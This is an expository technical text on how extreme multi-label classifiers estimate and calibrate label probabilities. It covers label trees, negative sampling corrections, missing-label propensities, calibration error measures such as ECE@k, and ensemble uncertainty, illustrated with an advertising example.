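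Beam search reduces computation by keeping only the b best nodes at each level, but it can miss the best label. If two nodes have estimates of 0.6 and 0.5, a search with b = 1 follows the first. If that node has two labels with estimates of 0.3 each, while the other has a label with an estimate of 0.5, the search returns a label with 0.3 instead of the one with 0.5.

A threshold also limits the search, since one can drop every node whose estimate is below it. If the estimates satisfy the same constraints as true probabilities and add up to at most 5 for an item, a search for labels above 0.04 in the Amazon-670K tree evaluates at most about 5,000 nodes. At the threshold of 0.0067 for clicks worth 3 dollars, the limit rises to about 30,000, so low thresholds remove part of the tree's advantage.

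When adverts differ in value, the agency wants the k adverts with the highest expected earnings, a_j q_j + b_j, where a_j is the value of a click and b_j is minus the fee. Wydmuch orders the search by an upper limit on these earnings, which for each node is its estimate times the largest a_j below it, plus the largest b_j below it. No advert below a node can have higher expected earnings than the node's limit, so the first k adverts the search reaches are the best ones. For a node with an estimate of 0.02 and adverts worth up to 300 cents per click, the limit is 4 cents after the 2-cent fee.

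### How node errors reach the leaves

Write p̂_v for the estimate of p_v. The error at a node has two sources, the node's own estimate and the error inherited from its parent:

|η_v − q_v| ≤ η_parent(v) |p_v − p̂_v| + p̂_v |η_parent(v) − q_parent(v)|

Since p̂_v is at most 1, one can drop it from the last term. Applying the same step to the parent, and so on up to the root, gives the bound for a label:

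|η_j − q_j| ≤ Σ_v η_parent(v) |p_v − p̂_v|

The sum runs over the nodes on the path to label j, and the root counts as having a parent with probability 1. If each node trains on a strongly proper loss with constant λ, its error is at most √((2/λ) × regret_v), where regret_v is the node's regret on this item. So

|η_j − q_j| ≤ Σ_v η_parent(v) √((2/λ) × regret_v)

The table applies both bounds to the lights advert, with log loss (λ = 4) and estimates that are all slightly too high.

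| Node | p_v | Estimate | Parent's probability | Log loss regret | Term from the error | Term from the regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any advert | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.0204 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| Cycling adverts | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.0070 | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| Lights advert | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.0056 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Sum | | | | | 0.130 | 0.136 |

The tree's estimate is 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.0525, so the error is 0.0225, about a sixth of either bound. The agency would buy the space, because the estimate is above its threshold of 0.04, and lose half a cent per display. Most of the slack in the bounds comes from dropping p̂_v. If each term keeps the estimates of the nodes below it, the three terms are 0.00875, 0.00875 and 0.005, which add up to exactly 0.0225.

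Both bounds are zero when every node's estimate is exact, so label trees are consistent for η_j whatever the tree's shape. The bounds are weak for rare labels, because an error of 0.1 at the root adds 0.1 to the bound for every label, even one with a probability of one in a million. Relative errors are more informative for such labels. The three estimates are too high by factors of 1.2, 1.25 and 1.17, which multiply to 1.75. If 20 nodes on a path each had estimates 5% too high, the label's estimate would be 2.65 times its true probability.

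Trees also need the correct link at every node, even if the agency only wants a ranking. In one-vs-all, any increasing distortion shared by all labels leaves their order unchanged. A tree multiplies the distorted values, which can change the order. Suppose the nodes train on exponential loss, but the system converts their scores with the ordinary sigmoid. A label with node probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has η = 0.25 and keeps that value. Another with 0.9 and 0.25 has η = 0.225, but the sigmoid returns 0.75 and 0.37, whose product is 0.27, so the less probable label ranks first.

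### Accuracy and speed

Wydmuch and colleagues built their label tree, extremeText, on top of fastText and compared it with other systems of the time. The table shows the precision of the top label on Wiki-500K, which has 501,070 labels, and on Amazon-670K. The times are for Amazon-670K, and training is measured in CPU time.

| System | Method | Wiki-500K | Amazon-670K | Training | Prediction per item |
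|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | hierarchical softmax, one label picked at random | 32.7% | 25.5% | 2.7 hours | 7.8 ms |
| extremeText | label tree | 64.5% | 39.9% | 4.0 hours | 1.7 ms |
| Parabel | label tree, trained in batches | 66.1% | 41.6% | 8 minutes | 0.7 ms |
| PPDSparse | one-vs-all with sparse models | 70.2% | 45.3% | 1.7 hours | 66 ms |

Parabel's prediction time is for large batches, which suit it better than single requests. DiSMEC, the one-vs-all system with squared hinge loss, matched PPDSparse's precision but took 373 hours to train on Amazon-670K. One-vs-all was more accurate on these two datasets, by four to six points, but the trees predicted about 40 to 100 times faster than PPDSparse. On Delicious-200K, extremeText was also the most accurate, with 47.9% against 45.1% for PPDSparse.

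The large gap between fastText and extremeText overstates the harm from picking one label, because extremeText also had clustered trees, better weighting of words and regularisation. Wydmuch and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on six datasets and in two implementations, using frequency-based trees for both methods. The label tree had higher top-label precision every time, by 0.5 to 17.6 percentage points. On Amazon-670K, its lead was 1.1 points in one implementation and 3.2 in the other.

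These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but later systems kept the tree. AttentionXML, for example, combines one with a neural network. The tree can serve as the network's output layer, and each item then updates only the output weights of the nodes it trains. Wydmuch notes that shallow trees with many children per node have become popular because they run more efficiently on GPUs.

In the 2025 dissertation, Wydmuch estimated label probabilities with three label trees for each of nine benchmark datasets, which had up to 670,091 labels. Each node used logistic loss, and the labels were split until each cluster had at most 400. The decision rules used only the 100 highest estimates for each item, which reduced their time and memory by orders of magnitude with little effect on prediction quality.

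## Sampled negatives and missing labels

A label tree saves computation by training each node on few items. Many other systems save it by discarding most of the labels that do not apply to an item. In Amazon-670K, a developer may keep only one in a hundred of these roughly 670,000 labels. A model trained with a strictly proper loss then estimates the label frequencies in the reduced data, which are much higher than η. Labels that apply but were never recorded make the frequencies too low.

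### The shift from sampled negatives

Suppose training uses every present label and keeps each absent label with probability r. Over many visits to a page, an advert produces positive examples at a rate of η and negative examples at a rate of r(1 − η). The share of positives among its examples is therefore

q = η / (η + r(1 − η))

and a strictly proper loss has its minimum at this q. With r = 0.01, an advert with η = 0.02 gets an estimate of 0.02/0.0298 = 0.67. If the agency took such estimates at face value, it would buy space for every advert with a click probability above about 0.0004.

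The correction is simplest in terms of odds:

q/(1 − q) = (1/r) × η/(1 − η)

Multiplying the estimated odds by r gives the true odds. In the example, odds of 2.04 become 0.0204, which is a probability of 0.02. For a model with a sigmoid, this means adding ln r, here −4.6, to every score. Weighting each retained negative by 1/r instead restores the original conditional risk.

Sampling costs little precision for a tail label, because the uncertainty comes mainly from having so few positives.

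If r is the same for every label, the order of the labels does not change. But samplers often favour popular labels, which can change the order. Suppose training keeps a tenth of the negatives for an advert with η = 0.02 and a hundredth for one with η = 0.01. The estimates are 0.17 and 0.50, so the less probable advert ranks first until each estimate is corrected for its own sampling rate.

Someone who doesn't know r can fit a correction on held-out data that keeps all its negatives. Platt scaling suits this case because its intercept can absorb ln r. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested the approach on ensembles of decision trees. Resampling the training data left classification scores about the same or slightly better but made the probabilities less well calibrated, most of all for the rarest classes. One step of Platt scaling or isotonic regression restored calibration to roughly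 its original level.

### Sampled softmax

Softmax and contrastive losses often compare a present label with K others drawn from a distribution Q. This lowers the scores of the labels that Q favours. Suppose two adverts have click probabilities of 0.06 and 0.05 on a page, and the first is sampled as a negative ten times as often. The model then learns a ratio of roughly 0.006 to 0.05 and ranks the second advert well above the first.

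The standard correction subtracts ln(K Q(i)) from the score of each sampled label i. This divides the label's term e^(v_i) by its expected count in the sample, so the sum over the sample equals the full sum on average. Some bias remains because the loss takes the logarithm of that sum, but it shrinks as K grows. Even with a perfect correction, the model recovers only each label's share of the item's total probability, as it does with full softmax.

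*Correcting the LogQ Correction* (2025) refines this method for recommender systems. The present label is always in the comparison, so it does not come from Q. The paper excludes this label from the sampled competitors and uses their adjusted probabilities in the correction. The large production system it describes could not compute the exact probabilities because the catalogue was too big and the data kept arriving, so it approximates label frequencies with a compact table of counts. If the table puts a label's frequency at twice its true value, the learned e^(v_i) also doubles.

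*A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores* (2026) proposes drawing some negatives uniformly and the rest according to a dampened popularity, so that rare items appear more often. It also separates two uses of sampling. Approximating full softmax requires correcting for the sampling distribution Q. Developers who choose Q to train towards a different target can omit the correction, but they then need a rule for recovering the original quantity.

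### Hard negatives and shortlists

Both papers assume a sampler whose probabilities can at least be approximated. But random negatives teach a model little. On the bicycle page, an advert for hearing aids is easy to rule out, while one for a tandem holiday is harder. Developers therefore prefer hard negatives, which are absent labels that the model scores highly for the item. Extreme classifiers built on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, usually get them from a shortlist. A first stage that needs little compute picks candidate labels for each item, and the main network trains on these candidates and on the labels that apply.

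The rate r now depends on both the label and the item. Suppose an advert has η = 0.05 on page A, where it is always on the shortlist. Training keeps every negative, so the estimate of 0.05 is correct. On page B the advert has η = 0.01 and makes the shortlist in only 5% of training passes. The estimate there is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0495) = 0.17, so the agency would prefer page B. Correcting both estimates requires a different r for each page.

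In principle one could multiply the odds for each pair of page and advert by that pair's sampling rate, but nobody knows these rates, because the shortlist changes as the first stage trains and an advert's place on it depends on the scores of all the other adverts. If the rate were a fixed function of the advert's own score, sampling would have the same effect as the weakened negatives of asymmetric loss, and the link formula could undo it.

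Some sampling rates are zero. If an advert is on a page's training list only when somebody clicked it, all its examples from that page are positive, and the best output is 1 however small η is. Because the network shares its parameters across pages, these examples also raise the advert's scores on other pages. The error on the original pair would be harmless if the first stage chose candidates for new pages exactly as it did for training pages, because the network would never have to score that pair. But the first stage has also trained on the clicks, so it can shortlist an advert more readily on pages where someone clicked it. If training uses a pair with probability a when the label is present and b when it is absent, the learned odds are a/b times the true odds. Adding the true labels to every list sets a to 1.

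A label tree also selects its training items, but it repairs the estimates by multiplying by the probability of the selecting condition.

For a shortlist, a practical option is to run the whole pipeline on held-out items, without adding their true labels to the shortlist, and fit a correction to the resulting scores. A correction fitted to the pooled data would remove the average shift, but it could not distinguish page A from page B if both had the same score. Labels off the shortlist get no estimate, and assigning them zero probability gives infinite log loss whenever one of them applies.

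### Labels that nobody recorded

Wikipedia has about 500,000 categories. Spending one second on each would take almost six days per article (Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2022, *On Missing Labels, Long-tails and Propensities in Extreme Multi-label Classification*). Editors instead add the categories that come to mind. The article on the *Divine Comedy* had 15 labels when Jain, Prabhu and Varma (2016) used it as an example in *Extreme Multi-label Loss Functions*, but "Dante Alighieri" was not one of them.

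The usual model assumes that recorded labels are always correct and that a label j that applies is recorded with probability p_j, called its propensity. Label j is therefore recorded with probability p_j η_j, and training on the recorded labels with a strictly proper loss estimates this product instead of η_j. If a faulty tracker loses half the clicks on an advert with η = 0.06, the estimate is 0.03, so the agency doesn't show the advert and forgoes 1 cent per display.

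Sampling and missing labels can occur together. With η = 0.02, a propensity of 0.5 and r = 0.01, the label is recorded with frequency 0.01, and sampling raises this to 0.50. To recover η, one has to undo the sampling first, by multiplying the odds by 0.01, and then divide the resulting probability by 0.5.

### A loss that compensates for missing labels

If one knows the propensity p, one can build the correction into the loss. The new partial losses, ℓ̃_1 and ℓ̃_0, should give the right expected penalty whether or not the label truly applies. A label that does not apply is never in the record, so ℓ̃_0 = ℓ_0. A label that applies is in the record with probability p, which requires

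p ℓ̃_1 + (1 − p) ℓ_0 = ℓ_1

and therefore

ℓ̃_1 = (1/p) ℓ_1 − (1/p − 1) ℓ_0

Qaraei, Schultheis and colleagues (2021), in *Convex Surrogates for Unbiased Loss Functions in Extreme Classification With Missing Labels*, explain that the negative term removes loss that training wrongly added. Each recorded label represents 1/p items to which the label applies, and training wrongly added ℓ_0 for the 1/p − 1 of them whose label is missing. At p = 0.25, the penalty for a recorded label is therefore 4ℓ_1 − 3ℓ_0.

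Subtracting one convex function from another can give a non-convex one. For hinge loss at p = 0.25, the slope of ℓ̃_1 is −4 for scores below −1, −7 between −1 and 1, and −3 above 1. The slope decreases at a score of −1, so ℓ̃_1 is not convex. Schultheis, Qaraei and colleagues (2020) point out this problem for hinge loss in *Unbiased Loss Functions for Extreme Classification With Missing Labels*.

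Logistic loss keeps its convexity, because ℓ_0 − ℓ_1 is simply the score v, and the formula reduces to

ℓ̃_1(v) = ln(1 + e^(−v)) − (1/p − 1)v

For a recorded label, the corrected loss falls without limit as the score v rises. The correction changes the slope of the loss from q − y to q − y/p, so at p = 0.25 a recorded label pulls the estimate q towards 4, which is above any possible probability. Over many similar items, the unrecorded cases offset this pull, and the estimate balances at the true probability η. If a network can single out the four recorded positives of a tail label, no unrecorded cases offset the pull, and the network can lower its training loss forever by raising the scores of those positives.

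The compensated loss also varies more from sample to sample. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* shows that for small propensities its variance is about 1/p times that of the original loss on complete labels. The paper also proves that the formula above is essentially the only unbiased loss, so no other has lower variance. In its bounds on the error of a fitted model, compensation multiplies the part that shrinks with more data by (2 − p)/p, which is 7 at p = 0.25. Training on the observed labels without compensation avoids this factor, but adds a term that does not shrink with more data. In the paper's experiments, the compensated losses sometimes needed so much extra regularisation that the benefit disappeared.

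Qaraei and colleagues therefore compensate the 0-1 loss first and then replace it with a convex one. The result is the ordinary loss with a weight of 2/p − 1 on recorded labels. It is convex and never negative, and it improved several extreme classifiers on measures that adjust for propensity. It does not recover η, however. The best estimate under log loss has odds of

(2 − p)η / (1 − pη)

The estimated odds equal 1 when η is one half, so decisions at that threshold are correct. For a rare label with a small propensity, the estimate is almost twice η. At p = 0.25, an advert with η = 0.025 gets an estimate of 0.042, and the agency buys it at a loss unless it first inverts the formula to recover η.

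Another method applies log loss to p σ(v), treating it as the probability that the label is recorded. The expected loss has its minimum at σ(v) = η. The loss is never negative, but it is not convex, because the penalty for an unrecorded label levels off at −ln(1 − p) as the score rises.

### Where the propensities come from

All of these methods need p_j, which cannot be determined from the recorded labels alone. If a label appears on 3% of similar items, η might be 0.03 with every case recorded, or 0.30 with one case in ten recorded. Wydmuch reviews the assumptions under which p_j can be determined. The weakest in effect requires that the label be almost certain for some items, so that its highest recorded frequency is approximately p_j. This fails for adverts, because nobody is certain to click on them.

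Jain and colleagues instead infer the propensity from how often the label occurs. For a label with N_j recorded examples among N training items, their formula is

p_j = 1 / (1 + C (N_j + B)^(−A)), with C = (ln N − 1)(B + 1)^A

They fitted A and B using extra information from Wikipedia and Amazon. For Wikipedia, they assumed that an article in a category also belongs to all of that category's parents, and counted the absent parents as missing labels. For Amazon, they used records of products that customers viewed or bought together. With their Amazon values, A = 0.6 and B = 2.6, a label in Amazon-670K with four examples has a propensity of 0.11 and one with 1,000 examples has 0.71. Many papers use the averages of the Wikipedia and Amazon values, A = 0.55 and B = 1.5, for other datasets.

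The formula's main use is evaluation. Propensity-scored precision counts each correct label as 1/p_j instead of 1, so the label with four examples counts as 9.4. If the propensities are right, the result is an unbiased estimate of precision on the complete labels.

Schultheis and colleagues argued in 2022 that the formula fails to distinguish rare labels from unrecorded ones. A label may be rare because it seldom applies. Copying a dataset many times adds no information about missing labels, yet it drives every propensity towards 1. A hundred copies of Amazon-670K would raise the propensity of a label with four examples from 0.11 to 0.50. The Wikipedia fit used only about 40,000 of the 500,000 categories, and about 300,000 have no subcategories, so the procedure could never count them as missing. Individual labels also lie far from the fitted curve. The propensity probably varies across items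 too, since editors will rarely omit "Italy" from an article with Italy in its title.

The clearest evidence is that one classifier on Amazon-670K had a propensity-scored precision of 326% for its top label. True precision cannot exceed 100%, so the weights on the classifier's correct predictions were on average at least three times too large. Papers usually divide by the highest score that any prediction could get, which hides the problem. This keeps the order of the models, but the result no longer estimates precision.

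One can still defend the weights as a deliberate way to reward rare labels, which may be worth more to users. Jain and colleagues report higher click rates in sponsored search on Bing, but that gain could come from favouring rare labels whether or not the propensities were right. Schultheis, Qaraei and colleagues found that a weight of 1/p − 1 worked better than the 2/p − 1 their theory gave. This suggests that rarity drove part of the benefit, since 1/p − 1 is zero when p = 1 and so would ignore the positives of a label that is always recorded. The weights also reward rare labels only weakly. In the 2023 experiment by Schultheis and colleagues on AmazonCat-13K, keeping only the 1,000 most common labels lowered propensity-scored precision at five predictions by 18%, but lowered macro-precision, which counts every label equally, by 90%.

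The best test of the formula as a correction uses Yahoo R3, a set of user ratings for 1,000 items. Users picked the training items from recommendations, but the test items were drawn at random, so the test propensities are known. The 2022 paper trained models with the compensated log loss, using several sets of propensities, and measured the true precision of the top label, with standard errors of about two points.

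| Propensities used in training | Precision |
|---|---|
| None (every p_j = 1) | 60.8% |
| Jain and colleagues' formula, usual A and B | 66.0% |
| The same formula, A and B fitted to this dataset | 48.6% |
| A power of the label's frequency, fitted | 63.5% |
| A more flexible curve, fitted | 71.2% |
| Learned together with the classifier | 68.1% |
| Measured for each label on unbiased ratings | 73.7% |

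The usual formula worked better than no correction, although it fitted the measured propensities badly. Fitting its parameters gave worse results, because many of the measured values lay outside the range that the formula can produce for such a small dataset. Measuring propensities directly worked best, which is a reason to pay annotators to check a random sample of labels where possible.

Wrong propensities can also reverse the ranking of two models. On synthetic data whose labels went missing according to Jain and colleagues' formula, two models had true precisions of 78.5% and 70.2%. Scoring with the correct propensities gave 78.7% and 70.3%. Scoring with power-law propensities gave 102.0% and 133.6%, which puts the worse model first.

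### Errors in both directions

Reid and Williamson consider a different kind of error, in which each training label flips with the same probability α, below one half, whether it is present or absent. The recorded frequency is then

η_α = α + (1 − 2α)η

They call a loss robust at η if some estimate minimises the conditional risk for both η and η_α. A strictly proper loss has only one minimiser for each, and the two differ unless η is one half, so the loss is not robust at any other η. This applies to every convex proper loss, since all of them are strictly proper, and to any non-convex loss that is strictly proper.

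The result concerns probability estimates, and it assumes symmetric flips at a constant rate and a model that can minimise the risk separately for each item. Symmetric flips never move η across one half, so they don't change decisions at that threshold. They do change decisions at the agency's threshold of 0.04. With α = 0.01, every advert with η between 0.031 and 0.04 appears to be worth buying. Missing labels can change decisions even at one half, since a label with η = 0.8 and a propensity of 0.5 has a recorded frequency of 0.4.

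Long and Servedio had earlier found a worse failure with restricted models. They constructed a simple task on which boosting with a convex margin loss ends up with 50% accuracy under any nonzero amount of label noise.

For tail labels, false positives are a greater danger than missing labels. Missing labels scale a small probability down by a factor, whereas false positives add a constant that can be much larger than the probability itself. With a false-positive rate of α = 0.01, a label with η = 0.001 has a recorded frequency of 0.011. The propensity methods assume that there are no false positives, which Jain and colleagues call a mild assumption because one could hire people to remove wrong tags. In Amazon-670K, wrongly adding a label to one item in 100,000 would give about five false positives to a label that has four real ones.

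## How well calibrated extreme classifiers are

Improper losses, short training runs, sampled negatives and missing labels all distort an extreme classifier's probability estimates, some upwards and some downwards. Theory doesn't give their net effect on a finished system, so one has to compare its estimates with observed frequencies. In *Labels in Extremes*, Ullah, Schultheis, Zhang and Babbar made the first systematic comparison, using nine models and seven benchmark datasets. The models are the linear classifier DiSMEC, a probabilistic label tree, AttentionXML, three transformers (LightXML, CascadeXML and Renee) and three models that also learn from the text of the labels (NGAME, GalaXC and Gandalf).

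### Why the usual error looks perfect

EUR-Lex, a collection of legal documents, has 3,956 possible labels, with about 5.3 assigned to each document. Renee's expected calibration error (ECE) on this dataset is only 0.05% over all labels, but 9.25% over the five labels it ranks highest for each document.

The gap comes from easy negatives. Renee gives nearly every label an estimate close to zero and is nearly always right to do so. The top five labels make up only 0.13% of all estimates, so an average error of 9.25 points on them adds about 0.01 points to the overall ECE. A useless model that returned zero for every label would have an ECE of only 0.13%, the average label frequency.

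Ullah and colleagues therefore measure the error only on the labels that a system would actually predict:

ECE@k = the average of |q − κ(q)| over the k highest-ranked labels of each item

Here κ(q) is the fraction of positives among these top-k predictions with estimate q. The paper's formula sums the k errors, but its reported figures are averages. To estimate ECE@k, they pool the top-k predictions for all test items and sort them into ten bins of equal width. They then average the gap between mean estimate and observed frequency across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

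Ten bins are too coarse for the agency because its threshold of 0.04 falls inside the lowest bin, which runs from 0 to 0.1. Suppose a model returns 0.02 for adverts with a click frequency of 0.08, and equally often returns 0.08 for adverts with a frequency of 0.02. The bin shows no error, but the agency makes the wrong decision every time. Using more bins doesn't fully solve the problem. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes how too few bins smooth away real errors, while too many inflate the measured error.

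### Calibrated labels and miscalibrated top choices

ECE@k can be large even if the estimates for each label are perfectly calibrated. Ullah and colleagues give an example with two equally common items and two labels.

| | Label 1: true probability | Label 1: estimate | Label 2: true probability | Label 2: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Item 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

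Both labels are calibrated, because label 1 applies to 70% of the cases where its estimate is 0.7 and the estimates for label 2 are exact. When the model predicts only the top label for each item, it picks label 2 for item 1 and label 1 for item 2. Among these top predictions, the estimate 0.7 occurs only on item 2, where the true probability is 0.6. Averaged over the two items, ECE@1 is therefore 5%, although the model picks the right label both times.

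The bias arises because label 2's estimate reveals which item is being classified, while label 1's does not, and label 1 comes first only on the item where its probability is below average. If label 2's values were swapped, label 1 would come first only on item 1, and its estimate of 0.7 would be too low. The bias vanishes if every estimate is correct given the full list of estimates for the item, because that list determines which labels rank highest. This is a much stronger condition than calibration of each label.

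Noise in the estimates biases the highest one upwards. Suppose a hundred adverts all have a click probability of 0.04 on a page, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.06. The estimates are right on average, but the highest is almost certain to be 0.06. An advertiser with a threshold of 0.05 would buy the top advert on nearly every page and lose money. Fan, Si and Zhang (2022), in *Calibration Matters*, call this maximization bias and propose a correction that adjusts for the variance of the predictions. The bias matters in advertising because predicted click rates affect bids and the prices advertisers pay.

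A correction meant for the top choices should therefore learn from top choices. One fitted to all predictions would miss the effect of selection.

### The errors before and after correction

Ullah and colleagues corrected each model with isotonic regression, using one map from estimates to frequencies for all labels. The table gives ECE@5 in percent, before and after this correction.

| Model | EUR-Lex | AmazonCat-13K | Wiki-500K | Amazon-670K |
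|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiSMEC (linear) | 32.86 → 0.05 | 58.38 → 0.05 | not reported | 17.76 → 0.04 |
| Label tree | 9.67 → 0.96 | 4.63 → 0.05 | 13.30 → 0.04 | 19.70 → 0.04 |
| AttentionXML | 10.90 → 0.32 | 2.65 → 0.04 | 10.01 → 0.05 | 16.11 → 0.02 |
| LightXML | 13.28 → 0.26 | 4.16 → 0.01 | 10.23 → 0.03 | 12.86 → 0.05 |
| CascadeXML | 12.76 → 0.43 | 8.28 → 0.13 | 12.26 → 0.03 | 14.54 → 0.04 |
| Renee | 9.25 → 0.59 | 3.60 → 0.06 | 10.13 → 0.04 | 14.94 → 0.05 |

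Two of the corrected values are doubtful because the paper elsewhere gives 0.50 for DiSMEC on EUR-Lex and 0.20 for AttentionXML on Amazon-670K. These are closer to the errors measured with bins of equal size, 0.36 and 0.26. Whichever values are right, the correction removed nearly all of the measured error, and it takes only a few minutes once the top-k predictions exist. Platt scaling did worse, leaving errors of 2.3% to 8.1% on Amazon-670K.

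Without correction, the transformers and AttentionXML are overconfident, especially on the larger datasets. Their high estimates are too high and their low ones too low. DiSMEC and the label tree, also uncorrected, are underconfident, so labels apply more often than estimated.

NGAME and GalaXC train vectors for items and labels with a contrastive loss and then fit a yes-or-no classifier for each label. Their probability estimates cluster in the middle of the range. On the two datasets with label text, their ECE@5 was between 18% and 29%, compared with 10% to 13% for Renee and Gandalf, which train with cross-entropy. The order differs for the top label alone. On LF-AmazonTitles-131K, NGAME had the lowest ECE@1 of the four, at 11.1%, and Renee the highest, at 24.3%. The evidence that contrastive training harms calibration therefore depends on how many top labels are counted, and the models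 also differ in more than their loss.

Calibration error tends to grow with the number of labels. Ullah and colleagues report this trend for Renee from EUR-Lex up to Amazon-3M, which has millions of labels, and attribute it to having less data per label. Renee's error is much lower on AmazonCat-13K than on EUR-Lex, even though AmazonCat-13K has more labels. This supports their explanation, because AmazonCat-13K has 449 training items per label and EUR-Lex has 21. But Amazon-3M also has over 20 training items per label, so scarce data can't be the whole explanation. The datasets also differ in subject and text length.

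A separate experiment varied only the loss used to train Renee on Amazon-670K. With cross-entropy, precision at five was 40.5% and ECE@5 was 15.5%. Focal loss reduced the calibration error to 11.3%, but precision fell to 28.8%. Asymmetric loss did worse than cross-entropy on both measures, with a precision of 37.7% and a calibration error of 27.3%, so its ranking gains on images did not carry over. If the outputs went through the ordinary sigmoid, as they usually do, part of the calibration error for focal and asymmetric loss comes from using the wrong link.

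The results on shortlists are mixed. LightXML shortlists clusters of labels before it scores individual labels. In this comparison, its calibration error was highest with random clusters and lower with its usual clusters, and the error was lower still for ELIAS, a related model that learns its clusters during training. But Renee, which does not use a shortlist, was less well calibrated than LightXML on Amazon-670K. The biases that shortlists can introduce are evidently not the largest source of error in these models.

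### How much the low errors prove

An ECE@5 near zero is a modest achievement after isotonic regression, which fits one increasing function to the pooled predictions. Amazon-670K supplies about 765,000 predictions, enough that the fit should remove nearly all the pooled calibration error whenever the true frequency rises with the estimate.

The Brier score also includes the error that remains after the correction. For LightXML's top five labels on Amazon-670K, the correction lowered the score from 17.5% to 15.4%, removing about an eighth of the squared error. The rest is noise and grouping loss. LightXML's precision at five on this dataset is 38.5%, so returning 0.385 for each of the same five labels would give an ECE@5 of zero but a Brier score of 23.7%.

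Ullah and colleagues also fitted the correction to test data. They split the test set into parts and corrected each part with a map fitted to the others. No prediction influenced its own correction, so the procedure is sound as a measurement. But it assumes a large labelled sample from the same population as the items the system will later classify. An agency whose adverts and visitors change every month would have an older sample, so its errors would probably be larger.

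DiSMEC's large errors may come partly from how Ullah and colleagues converted its scores to probabilities. They rescaled the scores linearly, so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. But DiSMEC trains on squared hinge loss, whose link turns a score v into the probability (1 + v)/2, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. If the scores run from −1.2 to 3, the link gives a score of 0.5 a probability of 0.75, while rescaling gives it 0.40. A few very high scores can therefore make other estimates too low, which matches the underconfidence in the results.

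The figures for AmazonCat-13K support the same conclusion. DiSMEC's ECE@1 on this dataset is 83%. Since a frequency cannot exceed 100%, an underconfident model with this error must give its top label an average estimate below 17%. Under the loss's own link, that would correspond to an average score of about −0.66 for the best label, which is hard to believe on a dataset with plenty of data. This is an inference, because the study did not test the other reading. The corrected figures don't depend on this inference, since isotonic regression can undo any increasing rescaling.

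None of these figures account for missing labels. The test data lack labels for the same reasons as the training data, so the correction matches estimates to recorded label frequencies rather than true ones.

### When labels differ in value

An increasing map shared by all labels keeps each item's ranking of labels, so it leaves precision@k unchanged. Isotonic regression can give two labels the same value, but the original scores can break such ties. Fitting a separate map for each position in the ranking can reorder labels, and it lowered CascadeXML's top-label precision on Amazon-670K from 48.6% to 48.3%.

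Even when all labels share one map, correcting the estimates can change decisions that weight labels differently. In the first section's example, the agency shows advert A (300 cents per click, estimate 0.01) instead of advert B (50 cents, estimate 0.05) because A's expected earnings are higher. Suppose the correction lowers 0.01 to 0.004 and 0.05 to 0.04. The expected earnings become 1.2 cents for A and 2 cents for B, so the agency switches to B. B has the higher probability both before and after the correction, so precision@1 stays the same.

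The switch is right if the map is accurate for both adverts. But the map is an average over all labels, so it may be wrong for either advert. If A's true probability is 0.01 and B's is 0.04, the correction costs the agency 1 cent per display. The map is also less reliable for adverts like A, which have low probabilities and high value, because it was fitted only to top-five predictions. Among those, an estimate of 0.01 appears only when hardly any label looks likely for the item.

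### Calibration of individual labels

Ullah and colleagues leave the calibration of individual labels to future work. Henning and colleagues criticise ECE@k because it pools labels, so one label's overconfidence can cancel another's underconfidence. They also doubt that a good k exists when the number of labels varies widely between items. In MIMIC-III, a set of about 53,000 medical notes with 8,930 possible codes, a note has 16 codes on average, with a standard deviation of 8.

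Henning and colleagues' measure treats each label separately. It sorts estimates of at least 0.5 and those below 0.5 into separate bins, usually five for each group. It then averages the gaps with equal weight for every bin, so the positive predictions count as much as the far more numerous negative ones. A split at 0.5 would be of little use to the agency, but they allow a different threshold where the application calls for one.

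BiomedBERT, a transformer for medical text, and PLM-ICD, a model designed for medical codes, were both trained with cross-entropy. The table gives their average errors per label on the test notes, in percent.

| Codes | Number of codes | BiomedBERT | PLM-ICD |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 training examples | 144 | 14.4 | 9.6 |
| 100 to 999 | 877 | 16.3 | 14.5 |
| Fewer than 100 | 7,909 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
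| All | 8,930 | 3.8 | 5.9 |

The low error for rare codes does not mean the models estimate them well. Many rare codes never receive a positive prediction, and an estimate near zero is nearly calibrated for a code that almost never applies. Since rare codes make up 89% of the labels, easy negatives distort this average too. PLM-ICD has the higher overall error, although it is better calibrated on the frequent and middle groups and classifies more accurately.

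Larger label sets have too few positives per label in the test data to check most labels individually, under any binning scheme. The test set of Amazon-670K, for example, has about 834,000 positives for 670,091 labels, or 1.2 per label. Pooling labels of similar frequency is a compromise. Henning and colleagues cite 2021 work by Kranzlein and others that evaluates and corrects such groups separately. Evaluating the groups separately would expose errors that depend on frequency, but not errors that cancel within a group.

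### Uncertainty from several models

A calibrated estimate of 0.05 can be based on thousands of similar pages or very few. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Extreme Classification*, try to tell these cases apart by training ten models and comparing their estimates. Each model trains on a random resample of the data, on hard negatives that earlier models got wrong, or on both.

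They compute several measures for each label, including total uncertainty, which is the entropy of the average estimate. Knowledge uncertainty is total uncertainty minus the average entropy of the individual estimates, which leaves the part due to disagreement between models. All ten models might return 0.05 for one advert, while five return 0.01 and five return 0.09 for a second. Total uncertainty is 0.199 nats for both adverts, but knowledge uncertainty is zero for the first and 0.019 for the second.

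Computing these measures for every label would be slow, so Jiang and colleagues use beam search in a label tree and treat all labels outside the top 100 as having almost zero probability. On EUR-Lex, this cut the computation time from 49 minutes to under 2 minutes.

On Amazon-670K, the area under the ROC curve for detecting wrong predictions from the scores rose from 81% with a single model to about 96% with an ensemble. On Amazon-3M, the ensembles did no better than a single model, at 75% to 77%. The scores, added up over an item's labels, can also help identify items from a different dataset. Using these sums, models trained on Amazon-670K recognised almost perfectly that EUR-Lex documents came from a different dataset, but did no better than chance on AmazonCat-13K, whose items resemble their training data.

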